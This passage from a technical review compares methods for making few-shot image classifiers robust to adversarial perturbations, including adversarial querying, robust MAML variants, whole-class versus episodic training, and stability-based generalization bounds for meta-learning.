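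Adversarial querying helps a great deal, since all of these learners had almost no robust accuracy after ordinary training. But a classifier that always picks the same one of the five classes would score 20% under any attack. With one shot, only R2-D2 beats that score, and by less than a percentage point. With five shots, R2-D2 beats it by 11.5 points and MAML by 3.

The improvement does not seem to come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless for computing attacks. On five-shot CIFAR-FS, R2-D2 trained with adversarial querying classified 44.80% of attacked images correctly when Goldblum and colleagues used its own gradients to compute the attack. Its accuracy was higher, 59.68%, when they computed the attack on a different network. If masking explained the improvement, the attack from the other network should have lowered accuracy more.

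### Why the query set is the one to attack

Adversarial querying minimizes the robust transfer risk, measured on training tasks rather than new ones. Since the attacker will alter only query images, training should alter only those too.

The other choices minimise different losses. If only the support set is attacked, training minimises the loss on clean queries of a model that adapted to attacked images, so it doesn't reward correct answers to attacked queries. If both sets are attacked, training does reward those answers, but only from a model that adapted to attacked images. A user who then adapts the model to clean images gets a different $u$, which training never evaluated.

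Goldblum and colleagues compared the options with MAML, including their own implementation of ADML. They also varied the adaptation at test time, using either clean support images or images that seven-step PGD had altered. The robust accuracies were:

| Data set and adaptation at test time | Attacks on query set | Attacks on both sets | ADML |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 5-shot, clean | 23.07% | 22.55% | 18.49% |
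| miniImageNet, 5-shot, adversarial | 23.29% | 23.03% | 20.23% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot, clean | 17.90% | 19.07% | 16.63% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot, adversarial | 17.87% | 19.14% | 17.78% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot, clean | 95.85% | 77.73% | 94.19% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot, adversarial | 96.14% | 95.65% | 94.82% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot, clean | 88.72% | 82.23% | 86.87% |
| Omniglot, 1-shot, adversarial | 89.01% | 88.97% | 87.35% |

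On five-shot miniImageNet, attacking the support set as well as the query set during training changes robust accuracy by half a point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on this benchmark. It also lowers clean accuracy from 33.45% to 29.98%. The one-shot test is the exception, with robust accuracy of 19.07% when both sets are attacked and 17.90% when only the query set is. However, both figures are below 20%, and the models' clean accuracy was only 22.39% and 21.42%. Because the models had learned almost nothing, the difference between them is weak evidence.

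ADML has higher clean accuracy (47.75%) but lower robust accuracy (18.49%) than MAML with adversarial querying. This fits its design, since half of its updates score the model on clean queries. Under attack, ADML keeps about 39% of its correct answers, while MAML with adversarial querying keeps about 69%. Yin and colleagues had measured a far higher robust accuracy for ADML, 57.03%, using a milder, single-step attack.

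On Omniglot, the model that trained with attacks on both sets gets 95.65% right if it also adapts to attacked images at test time, but 77.73% if it adapts to clean ones. That is lower than the 82.28% of a MAML model that never trained on attacked images. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that such networks need adversarial adaptation at test time to avoid a massive loss of robustness. Their Omniglot figures support this, but on five-shot miniImageNet, adapting to clean images lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

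Fitting a classifier to an attacked support set can also hurt performance outside meta-learning. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) starts from a network trained on ordinary batches of images and fits a linear classifier to the few examples of each new task. Training the classifier on attacked copies of these examples lowered performance, and making the copies took extra computation.

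### Keeping some weight on clean queries

Adversarial querying never scores the model on a clean query image. *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats robustness instead as a penalty that can enter either loop with an adjustable weight. For $m$ training tasks, the objective is

$$\min_w \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[ L(u_j, Q_j) + \rho_{\text{out}}\, R(u_j, Q_j) \Big], \qquad u_j = \arg\min_{u} \Big[ L(u, S_j) + \rho_{\text{in}}\, R(u, S_j) \Big]$$

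where $R$ is the robust penalty, in the simplest case the loss on attacked images. The learner approximates the inner minimum with a few gradient steps from $w$. Setting both weights to zero gives ordinary MAML. With $\rho_{\text{in}} = 0$ and a very large $\rho_{\text{out}}$, the clean query loss no longer matters and the method becomes adversarial querying.

The version that Wang and colleagues recommend also has $\rho_{\text{in}} = 0$, but a moderate $\rho_{\text{out}}$:

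1. Draw a batch of four tasks and adapt $w$ to each clean support set with five gradient steps.
2. Attack the query images of each task, using the gradients of its adapted model.
3. Compute the clean query loss and the robust penalty for each adapted model.
4. Update $w$ with the gradient of the clean loss plus $\rho_{\text{out}}$ times the gradient of the penalty.

In one-shot tasks from miniImageNet, models with a penalty in both loops had nearly the same robust accuracy as models with a penalty in the outer loop only, at every test budget from 2/255 to 10/255. Adversarial adaptation at test time raised robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. When photographs were altered to activate a single neuron as strongly as possible, the altered images followed the outlines of the objects with either kind of robust training, but not with ordinary MAML.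 This agrees with the accuracy figures, but a few images for a randomly chosen neuron are weak evidence.

This result and the comparison by Goldblum and colleagues make a good case for leaving the support set clean, because the two groups reached the same conclusion with different budgets and weights on the clean loss. However, both groups used MAML, and robust accuracy was so low in both tests that neither could have shown a large drop.

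Wang and colleagues then made three additions. The first reduces the computation needed for training by replacing the ten-step attack with a single step from a random starting point. They tested the resulting models with ten-step PGD, avoiding the weakness of the original ADML experiments, and found no drop in robust accuracy.

Next, they added unlabelled photographs from ImageNet, as many as miniImageNet contains. Training on these photographs requires a penalty that works without labels, so they used the one from TRADES, an existing training method that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and for its attacked copy.

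The last addition is a contrastive task, which trains the network to give two versions of the same photograph similar feature vectors. The versions can be cropped or rotated copies, and an attacked copy counts as another version. If $r$ and $r^+$ are the feature vectors of two versions of one photograph, and the $r^-_i$ belong to other photographs, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r \cdot r^+ / T}}{e^{r \cdot r^+ / T} + \sum_i e^{r \cdot r^-_i / T}}$$

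where the constant $T$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. The loss is close to zero when the matching pair is much more similar than all the others. When $r^+$ comes from an attacked copy, training therefore pulls the features of the attacked image towards those of the clean one and away from other photographs. This deals directly with the problem that defeats a clean-trained extractor, whose features an attacker can move into the territory of another class.

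All the figures below are for one-shot miniImageNet, with ten-step PGD and a budget of 2/255:

| Training of MAML | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.6% | 3.17% |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% |
| Penalty, ten-step attacks | 40.9% | 22.9% |
| Penalty, one-step attacks | 40.82% | 23.04% |
| TRADES penalty | 39.06% | 23.56% |
| TRADES penalty, unlabelled images | 37.1% | 25.51% |
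| TRADES penalty, contrastive task | 38.60% | 26.81% |

With a moderate penalty, robust accuracy is two points lower than with adversarial querying, and clean accuracy is 11 points higher. Adding the contrastive task raises robust accuracy above that of adversarial querying. These robust accuracies are not comparable with those of Goldblum and colleagues, because the attack budget here is only a quarter as large as theirs.

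Wang and colleagues used the full 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-FS. With five shots, adversarial querying reached 52.32% clean and 33.96% robust accuracy, and the contrastive version reached 57.95% and 35.30%. The ranking is the same as on miniImageNet, but the gain in robust accuracy is smaller, at 1.3 points. R2-D2 with plain adversarial querying had already reached 69.25% and 44.80% on CIFAR-FS under 20 steps of PGD. The comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differ, but the choice of learner appears to matter more here than the refinements to MAML.

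### Which layers should adapt

A frozen layer keeps the robustness it gained in training, so MAML might do better if it adapted only its last layer, as R2-D2 and MetaOptNet do. Goldblum and colleagues tested this idea by applying the restriction in both training and use. On five-shot miniImageNet with adversarial querying, MAML's clean accuracy rose from 33.45% to 40.06% and its robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%. Adversarial adaptation changed the accuracies of both versions by less than half a percentage point.

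When Wang and colleagues made a similar change to their one-shot learner, clean accuracy instead fell from 40.9% to 37.46%, and robust accuracy barely changed, from 22.9% to 22.7%. Their test used fewer shots, a smaller budget and some weight on the clean loss, and any of these could explain the different result. Freezing the earlier layers therefore may not improve clean accuracy. In both experiments, though, adapting the whole network instead brought no worthwhile gain in robustness.

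### Which classifier should sit on top

MetaOptNet had the highest clean accuracy in the benchmark, but R2-D2 was more robust. The two learners differ both in the last layer and in the feature extractor below it. To separate the two influences, Goldblum and colleagues put all three classifiers on R2-D2's extractor and trained each combination with adversarial querying. The robust accuracies were:

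| Classifier on R2-D2's extractor | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 20.59% | 31.52% | 32.33% | 44.80% |
| Support vector machine | 18.81% | 24.68% | 29.57% | 41.90% |
| Nearest prototype | 18.24% | 28.39% | 26.48% | 40.59% |

Ridge regression performs best in every column. On five-shot miniImageNet it leads the support vector machine by almost seven points, far more than the usual variation between runs. After ordinary training, the two classifiers had nearly equal clean accuracy on the same extractor, 73.02% with ridge regression and 73.15% with the support vector machine. The advantage of ridge regression on this extractor therefore appears only with adversarial querying.

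Goldblum and colleagues offer no mechanism for this, though one might have expected a wide margin between clean images to help. The extractor also matters. MetaOptNet reached 28.08% on five-shot miniImageNet with its own, more powerful network, 3.4 points more than with R2-D2's.

Some architectural changes do not improve robustness. Filters that smooth a network's feature maps had made very large image classifiers more robust, but R2-D2's robust accuracy was 31.14% with them and 31.52% without them.

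### Later methods that train on few-shot tasks

*Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) trains the learner for five epochs on clean tasks, then for five on tasks with attacked queries, and repeats the cycle. This saves computation because only half of the epochs need attacks. Short adversarial phases don't work as well. With nine clean epochs and one attacked epoch per cycle, ProtoNet's one-shot robust accuracy was 17.97%, compared with 19.72% for equal phases.

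They took over the experimental setting of adversarial querying and tested with 20-step PGD, so their figures should be comparable with the original benchmark. These are the five-shot results on miniImageNet, with clean accuracy before the stroke and robust accuracy after it:

| Learner | Querying, as Goldblum and colleagues report | Querying, as Liu and colleagues report | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
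| ProtoNet | 52.04% / 27.99% | 39.89% / 26.01% | 44.81% / 27.89% |
| R2-D2 | 57.87% / 31.52% | 35.06% / 23.89% | 39.18% / 24.84% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.71% / 28.08% | 45.44% / 19.17% | 47.83% / 21.34% |

Training in alternating phases scores higher than the rerun of adversarial querying in every row, but never reaches adversarial querying's original scores. For R2-D2, clean accuracy is almost 23 points lower in the rerun than in the original. Liu and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for Adam. Goldblum and colleagues trained for 60 epochs with another optimiser and lowered the rate in stages. Poor tuning may therefore have lowered the scores of both methods in the rerun, and it is unclear whether alternating phases would still help a well-trained learner. R2-D2 is again more robust than MetaOptNet in the rerun, but ProtoNet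 is more robust than both.

Liu and colleagues also claim gains of 9.7 points in clean accuracy and 2.88 points in robust accuracy for MetaOptNet over the previous best results, but the two gains come from different models. Training with plain alternating phases gives the 9.7-point clean gain over adversarial querying with a TRADES loss, but the model's robust accuracy is slightly lower (21.34% against 21.87%). Adding TRADES to the alternating phases gives the 2.88-point robust gain but reduces the clean gain to 2.1 points.

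Some researchers dropped few-shot tasks from training entirely. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, argue that training on too many such tasks may overfit the network to the training classes. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation of Similarity* (2024) combines the two approaches by training one branch of the network on few-shot tasks to judge how similar images are, and another to name the training classes. The method periodically merges the branches' parameters into one model and returns the merged parameters to both. The attacks on each task start from perturbations that the branches share for each class, rather than from random noise as in ordinary PGD.

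The more recent methods are harder to compare with these. Lee and colleagues train their 2025 network on a mixture of clean images, images with Gaussian noise and examples from the single-step attack. They report 88.1% accuracy against the same attack at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 68.6% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Their formula applies the perturbation to feature maps inside the network, so these values of $\epsilon$ are not pixel budgets and cannot be compared with 8/255.

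*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses MAML to protect a radio-signal classifier, but redefines a training task as one attack method paired with one substitute model used to compute the attack. After training, the classifier adapts to an unfamiliar attack using a few examples of attacked inputs. The defender must therefore have already caught and labelled some of the attacker's inputs, which adversarial querying does not require. No method from 2025 or 2026 that trains on few-shot tasks appears to have a published miniImageNet score under Goldblum and colleagues' 20-step attack.

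## Is meta-learning needed, or will an ordinary robust feature extractor do?

Adversarial querying needs a long series of small tasks, each with its own adaptation and its own attack. A defender could avoid all this by pooling the images of every training class (64 classes in miniImageNet) and running ordinary adversarial training on the pool. This *whole-class training* solves

$$\min_{\phi, V} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(V\phi(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

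where $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $V$ is a linear layer that scores all 64 classes. After training, the defender discards $V$, freezes $\phi$ and fits a new last layer to the support images of each new task. Researchers call the alternative, training on tasks, *episodic training*.

Whole-class training is simpler, and one extractor works for any number of shots. But the training includes no adaptation, and its attacks push images across the boundaries between 64 known classes, while the user needs boundaries between five new ones. Published results differ on how much this matters.

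### The evidence for training on tasks

Goldblum and colleagues trained the networks of their four learners on all classes at once, using seven-step PGD, and then attached each learner's usual last layer. On five-shot miniImageNet, R2-D2 reached 25.33% robust accuracy this way, compared with 31.52% after adversarial querying. The other three learners scored 5.0 to 5.7 points lower than they did after adversarial querying. On five-shot CIFAR-FS, the gap ranged from 4.5 points for ProtoNet to 11.5 for R2-D2.

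The advantage is smaller with one shot, and for ProtoNet it disappears. On miniImageNet, ProtoNet scored 18.06% with whole-class training and 17.69% with adversarial querying, both below the 20% it would score by always predicting the same class. On CIFAR-FS, it scored 26.25% and 26.48%, respectively.

A stronger attack widens the gap. When PGD used 20 random starts instead of one, the whole-class R2-D2's accuracy on five-shot miniImageNet fell from 25.33% to 19.75%, while the model from adversarial querying lost only about one percentage point.

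However, the whole-class models were also poor on clean images. R2-D2 classified 39.13% of them correctly after whole-class training, against 57.87% after adversarial querying. Under the attack with 20 starts, each model's accuracy was about half its clean level, so the whole-class extractor was less accurate but no more fragile. Other groups get about 60% clean accuracy from whole-class training, though with different networks. Goldblum and colleagues combined common settings without searching for better ones, which may have put their whole-class models at a disadvantage.

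### Calibrated class centres

Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning through Simple Transfer*, took the opposite position. They describe the method in full in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*:

1. Train an extractor and a linear classifier on all training classes for 250 epochs, attacking each batch with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255.
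2. Keep a second copy of the extractor's weights. After each update, replace this copy with 0.999 times itself plus 0.001 times the current weights. Use the averaged copy from here on.
3. Freeze the extractor and compute a feature vector for each clean support image, taking the square root of every entry.
4. Find the two training classes whose average feature vectors lie nearest to the support vector $z$, and average all three vectors.
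5. With several shots, repeat step 4 for each support image and average the results to get one centre per class.
6. Scale the centres and the query's feature vector to length 1, and choose the class whose centre has the largest dot product with the query.

Step 4 is the calibration. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two nearest training-class centres, the new centre is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{3}\,(z + b_1 + b_2)$$

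One photograph may show its class from an odd angle or against an unusual background. A training-class centre averages hundreds of photographs, so it varies much less, and it pulls $\mu$ towards a region where real classes lie. But if two new classes have the same neighbours, $b_1$ and $b_2$ cancel in the difference between their centres. Before the scaling in step 6, that difference is a third of the difference between the two support vectors, so the calibration adds no information for telling these classes apart.

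With a ResNet-18 and 20-step PGD at 8/255, the method reached 61.30% clean and 33.41% robust accuracy on five-shot miniImageNet. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash ran adversarial querying on the same network, it reached 59.32% and 32.18%. On two DenseNet networks, the method's lead in robust accuracy grew to between 14 and 17 points, mainly because adversarial querying fell below 18%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash found it difficult to combine meta-learning with PGD training on larger networks. The method saved only a modest amount of time, training a wide residual network in about 90 hours instead of 100.

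The 1.2-point lead on ResNet-18 depends on more than the choice between tasks and whole classes. These are the results of removing parts of the method:

| Last layer on ResNet-18, 5-shot miniImageNet | Robust accuracy, ordinary weights | Robust accuracy, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 27.96% | 30.63% |
| Calibrated centres | 30.42% | 33.41% |

Without weight averaging, calibrated centres score below adversarial querying. Averaging could also be added to adversarial querying, but Subramanya and Pirsiavash mention it only for their own method. An ordinary linear classifier scores 1.6 points below adversarial querying, even with averaged weights. Goldblum and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it was 6.2 points.

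Even with a robust extractor, a model can be vulnerable to attack, depending on how its last layer is trained. An earlier calibration method draws many artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution and trains a classifier on them. On the averaged ResNet-18, this classifier had 59.78% clean accuracy but 19.49% robust accuracy. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the artificial vectors, which imitate the features of clean images, bias the classifier towards features that an attacker can change.

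Attacking the support images did much less harm. In one-shot tasks, the linear classifier's robust accuracy was 19.56% after learning from clean support images, 18.83% after learning from images altered by seven-step PGD, and 19.01% with 20-step PGD. The 95% margins of error are over 0.4 points, so the drop may be noise. This is a weak test because all three figures are below 20%.

On five-shot CIFAR-FS, calibrated centres scored 39.13% and the rerun of adversarial querying 34.24%. Both are below the 44.80% that Goldblum and colleagues originally reported for adversarial querying, using R2-D2 and a simpler network. Calibrated centres led the rerun by 7.2 points on photographs of birds, where training and test classes resemble each other, and by 0.9 points on a larger selection from ImageNet.

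Whole-class training can also use methods that prove robustness. Interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, the range of values that any input within the budget could produce. Subramanya and Pirsiavash used it to train an extractor for one-shot CIFAR-FS. With calibrated centres, 28.12% of answers stayed correct under PGD at 8/255, and 23.25% were provably robust. Unlike the certificates from random noise, these proofs cover separate changes to every pixel value.

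### Larger gains from a ResNet-12

Dong, Wang and colleagues also train on all classes at once, but classify queries by the nearest prototype. They add three components to ordinary adversarial training:

- A small auxiliary classifier learns to tell the features of attacked images from those of clean ones, so that the extractor keeps this information.
- A weighting scheme gives more influence to images whose label flips after few attack steps or whose loss rises most.
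- A "purifier" network moves the features of attacked images back towards those of the clean originals. The test attack computes its gradients through the purifier as well.

With a ResNet-12, the full method reached 64.60% clean and 50.71% robust accuracy on five-shot miniImageNet. Adversarial querying on the same network reached 64.47% and 30.80%. Adversarial training and prototypes alone reached 47.41% robust accuracy, so the method's other components account for only about 3 points of the 20-point lead.

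Episodic training alone does not explain the lead either. The robust MAML of Wang and colleagues, which also trains on tasks, reached 45.78% in the same comparison. That figure was measured with PGD and probably overstates its robustness. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) reports only 36.12% for the robust MAML under AutoAttack, and 47.59% for the 2022 whole-class method.

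The whole-class method also loses surprisingly little accuracy as the attack budget grows. At 16/255, twice the training budget, its robust accuracy under PGD was still 42.43%, while that of adversarial querying had dropped to 8.13%. Dong, Wang and colleagues suspect that meta-learners overfit, and they take this result as a sign of it. PGD might also work less well against their model and so overestimate its robustness, although the AutoAttack result makes a large overestimate less likely.

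### What the tests have in common

All four papers report 20-step PGD at 8/255 on five-shot miniImageNet, so their figures should be comparable. The table gives clean accuracy before the stroke and robust accuracy after it:

| Tested by | Network | Adversarial querying | Whole-class, plain | Whole-class, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2's | 57.87% / 31.52% | 39.13% / 25.33% | not tested |
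| Goldblum and colleagues | MetaOptNet's | 60.71% / 28.08% | 50.23% / 22.45% | not tested |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18 | 59.32% / 32.18% | 59.30% / 27.96% | 61.30% / 33.41% |
| Dong, Wang and colleagues | ResNet-12 | 64.47% / 30.80% | 60.65% / 47.41% | 64.60% / 50.71% |
| Dong, Koniusz and colleagues | ResNet-12 | 64.47% / 30.80% | not tested | 61.65% / 47.85% |

The last row repeats the 2022 figures for adversarial querying and adds a rerun of calibrated centres.

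The papers report similar robust accuracy for adversarial querying, between 28% and 32% in every row. Their results for plain whole-class training range from 22% to 47%, a much wider spread than the gap between the two kinds of training in most of these tests.

The choice of network cannot explain this. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried calibrated centres on five networks, and robust accuracy stayed between 32% and 36%. Dong, Wang and colleagues reached 37.95% with a network of only four convolutional blocks, though they used their full method.

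The two results for calibrated centres are especially hard to reconcile. Clean accuracy is almost the same in the original and the rerun, but robust accuracy is 14 points higher in the rerun. Robust accuracy in the rerun was still 45.23% under AutoAttack, which is normally stronger than PGD. Either the retrained extractor is more robust, or the two groups' attacks differ in ways not apparent from their stated settings.

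Differences in training are a plausible cause of the gap. Dong, Wang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 60 and 80. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained for 250 epochs and mention no such cuts. Long adversarial training can improve robustness on the training images while reducing it on new ones. None of the papers tests this explanation.

### Both kinds of training in one laboratory

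Dong, Koniusz and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, since they trained the same networks in both ways and tested both with AutoAttack. These are their five-shot results on CIFAR-FS:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | On tasks | 68.57% | 45.65% |
| ResNet-18 | On whole classes | 66.15% | 48.81% |
| ResNet-34 | On tasks | 72.44% | 49.85% |
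| ResNet-34 | On whole classes | 69.92% | 53.61% |

Training on tasks gives about 2.5 points more clean accuracy, while whole-class training gives 3 to 4 points more robust accuracy. One-shot results show the same pattern. These differences are much smaller than the 20 points in the earlier table and come from a single data set.

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the feature space. A task requires the network to separate only five classes, so the features of one class can form several clusters, some of them close to another class. A small change to the image may then be enough to move its features into the other class. Classifying among all the training classes at once forces the network to separate each class from all the others, which tends to produce one compact cluster per class.

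The two kinds of training also work well together. On five-shot CIFAR-FS, merging two episodically trained ResNet-12 branches gave 46.33% robust accuracy, and merging two whole-class branches gave 51.17%. Merging one of each gave 58.76% with the same number of parameters. Episodic training therefore seems useful, even if it is not the best choice alone.

Whole-class extractors may also transfer better to unfamiliar images. Dong, Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-FS and tested them on five-shot miniImageNet. Their method and adversarial querying both had clean accuracy of about 53%, but their method had a robust accuracy of 40.40%, compared with 18.81% for adversarial querying.

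### When labels are scarce or wrong

The comparison so far gives both methods the same correctly labelled images. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, argue that this favours whole-class training, because naming one of 64 classes takes more annotation effort than sorting images among the five classes of a task. They measure the effort as information $H$, spread over $N$ images. With $C$ classes, the expected share of correct labels is

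$$\frac{e^{H/N}}{C}, \qquad 0 \le H \le N \ln C$$

If annotators supply $H = N \ln 5$, they can label every image correctly among five classes, but among 64 classes only 5/64 of the labels, or about 8%, would be right.

Guan and colleagues derive a smaller upper bound on the generalization error of meta-learning, at equal effort, if $C_2^2 k < C_1$, where $C_1$ is the number of classes in the data set, $C_2$ the number per task and $k$ the number of images per class in a task. For five-way, one-shot tasks with one query image per class, $k = 2$ and $C_2^2 k = 50$, which is less than miniImageNet's 64 training classes. With five shots and one query image, $C_2^2 k = 150$ and the condition fails. Even when the condition holds, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

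Their experiments compare MAML with whole-class training on one-shot miniImageNet. With correct labels, the two have nearly the same accuracy, 46.81% for MAML and 47.04% for whole-class training. With 30% wrong labels, accuracy falls to 37.51% for MAML and 29.68% for whole-class training. The wrong labels mostly disturb the last layer in MAML, but they disturb every layer in whole-class training.

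Guan and colleagues use "robust" to mean robust to wrong labels and mixed tasks. They report no attacks on the input images, so their results support meta-learning for poorly labelled data but do not settle the dispute about adversarial robustness. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare episodic and whole-class training on the same network under attack. *Learning What Not to Learn* instead learns prompts for a large pretrained model, and the harmonic mean of its clean and robust accuracy rises from 19.96% with one image per class to 24.78% with four.

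## What does algorithmic stability say about performance on new tasks?

A meta-learner can do well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. The *generalization gap* is how much its transfer risk exceeds its average loss on the training tasks. Stability theory bounds this gap in terms of how much the learner's output depends on any single task or example. If replacing one hardly changes the output, the learner cannot have fitted that task or example closely. The bounds below apply to unaltered inputs.

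### Why a stable learner generalizes

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, worked out the argument for ordinary learning, where there is only one task. Let $u(S)$ be the model that a learner fits to a sample $S$ of $n$ independent examples from a task $D$. Write $L(u, S)$ for the model's average loss on the sample and $L(u, D)$ for its expected loss on a fresh example. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the same sample with another example $z'$ from $D$ in place of $z_i$. The learner has *uniform stability* $\beta$ if

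$$\big|\ell(u(S); z) - \ell(u(S^{(i)}); z)\big| \le \beta$$

for every sample, every replacement and every test point $z$. Bousquet and Elisseeff remove an example instead of replacing it, which changes $\beta$ by a factor of two at most.

The link to the generalization gap comes from swapping two examples. Both $z_i$ and $z'$ are random draws from the same task, and only the learner's choice of training set tells them apart. The expected loss of $u(S)$ on the fresh example $z'$ therefore equals the expected loss of $u(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i$, which is now the example left out of training. This gives

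$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(u(S), D) - L(u(S), S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(u(S^{(i)}); z_i) - \ell(u(S); z_i)\big] \le \beta$$

So the gap is at most $\beta$ on average. To limit it for a single sample, Bousquet and Elisseeff use McDiarmid's inequality: a quantity that depends on many independent inputs stays close to its average if no single input can change it much. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and $M$. Replacing one example then changes the expected loss by at most $\beta$ and the average training loss by at most $\beta + M/n$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

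$$L(u(S), D) \le L(u(S), S) + \beta + (2n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound shrinks with $n$ if $\beta$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ridge regression and support vector machines meet this condition because their penalty on large weights keeps $\beta$ on the order of $1/(\lambda n)$.

The term with $M$ remains even when $\beta$ is zero. For five classes with five shots, $M = 1$ and 95% confidence, it is 0.24. It comes from sampling rather than from a weakness of the method, because the average loss on 25 random examples varies between draws even if the learner always returns the same model. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a similar term in a related bound is unavoidable even for a very stable algorithm.

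If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $\beta$ can only be 1 or 0, because replacing an example either changes a predicted label somewhere or does not. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the margin grows. This loss is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate.

### Treating a whole task as one data point

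Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, applied this argument at two levels. At the upper level, the "examples" are the samples $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training tasks, and the learner's output is a way of adapting to a new task instead of a finished model. Write $w$ for the result of meta-training and

$$\hat R(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(u(w, S_j), S_j)$$

for the average loss on the training tasks. Two stability constants now matter. Replacing one training task may change the average loss on any task's sample by at most $\beta'$, and replacing one example during adaptation may change the loss at any point by at most $\beta$. In terms of replacements, Maurer's bound becomes

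$$R(w) \le \hat R(w) + \beta' + (2m\beta' + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} + \beta$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Everything except the last $\beta$ is the single-task bound with tasks in place of examples. It limits how much worse the learner will fit the sample of a new task than it fitted those of the training tasks.

A rule that fits its sample well may still do badly on other examples. Maurer illustrates this with a nearest-neighbour rule, which labels its own examples perfectly. The last $\beta$ covers this second risk. It needs no additional term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the transfer risk already averages over all possible support sets, so only the average gap within a task matters. If $\beta'$ is of order $1/m$ and $\beta$ of order $1/n$, the whole gap is of order $1/\sqrt{m} + 1/n$.

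A simpler case shows how much the number of tasks can do alone. Suppose that a developer has $K$ ready-made adaptation rules, for instance ten values of $\lambda$ with a fixed $w$. For each rule, the developer leaves out one example of a task, adapts to the others, tests on the omitted one, and averages the results over all examples and tasks. The rule with the lowest average wins. By Maurer's bound, its risk on new tasks, when it adapts to $n - 1$ examples, exceeds this average by at most

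$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With ten rules, 100 tasks, $M = 1$ and 95% confidence, this is 0.16. The number of examples does not appear because each test uses an example the adapted model has not seen.

Maurer also points out that the samples of different tasks are independent, while the examples within one sample are independent only once the task is known. Otherwise, they carry information about each other. For example, if the first few examples show that a task is hard, the others will probably be hard too.

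### Other bounds of this kind

When training evaluates each adapted model on a separate query set, the average query loss is unbiased within a task, and the bound does not depend on $\beta$. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) used stability to analyse this kind of training in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning*, and Guan, Liu and Lu (2022) gave a finer analysis. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021) studied MAML, treating new examples from the training tasks separately from entirely new tasks.

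Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, found existing bounds either hard to evaluate or too weak to be informative even in simple settings. They kept uniform stability for the examples within each task but used a PAC-Bayes bound across tasks. A PAC-Bayes bound grows with the distance between the distribution over models that was fixed before training and the one the learner ends up with.

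The table gives the order of the gap without logarithms. The rates for separate query sets are as Wang and Arora summarise them.

| Bound | Main assumptions | Order of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer | Bounded loss, stability at both levels | $1/\sqrt{m} + 1/n$ |
| Chen and colleagues | Smooth loss, separate query sets | $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Guan, Liu and Lu | Separate query sets, loss after adaptation convex or smooth in $w$ | $1/\sqrt{m}$, nearly optimal |
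| Fallah and colleagues | Strongly convex loss, separate query sets | $1/(mn)$ on training tasks, plus a distance term for new ones |
| Farid and Majumdar | Stability within tasks, PAC-Bayes across them | Depends on how far training moves the distribution |

The assumption of Guan, Liu and Lu can fail even when the original loss is convex and smooth. Wang and Arora cite counterexamples in which the loss after one adaptation step, as a function of $w$, is neither. Their own analysis makes assumptions only about the original loss.

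### Proximal meta-learning and uniform meta-stability

In proximal meta-learning, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ keeps each adapted model $u_j$ close to $w$, and $w$ then moves a fraction $\gamma\lambda$ of the way towards the average of the $u_j$. Wang and Arora start from $w = 0$ and repeat this for $T$ rounds. Whenever $w$ leaves the set of allowed parameters, they return it to the nearest point of that set. The learner can adapt by minimising the penalised loss exactly, or by taking $K$ gradient steps and averaging the points along the way.

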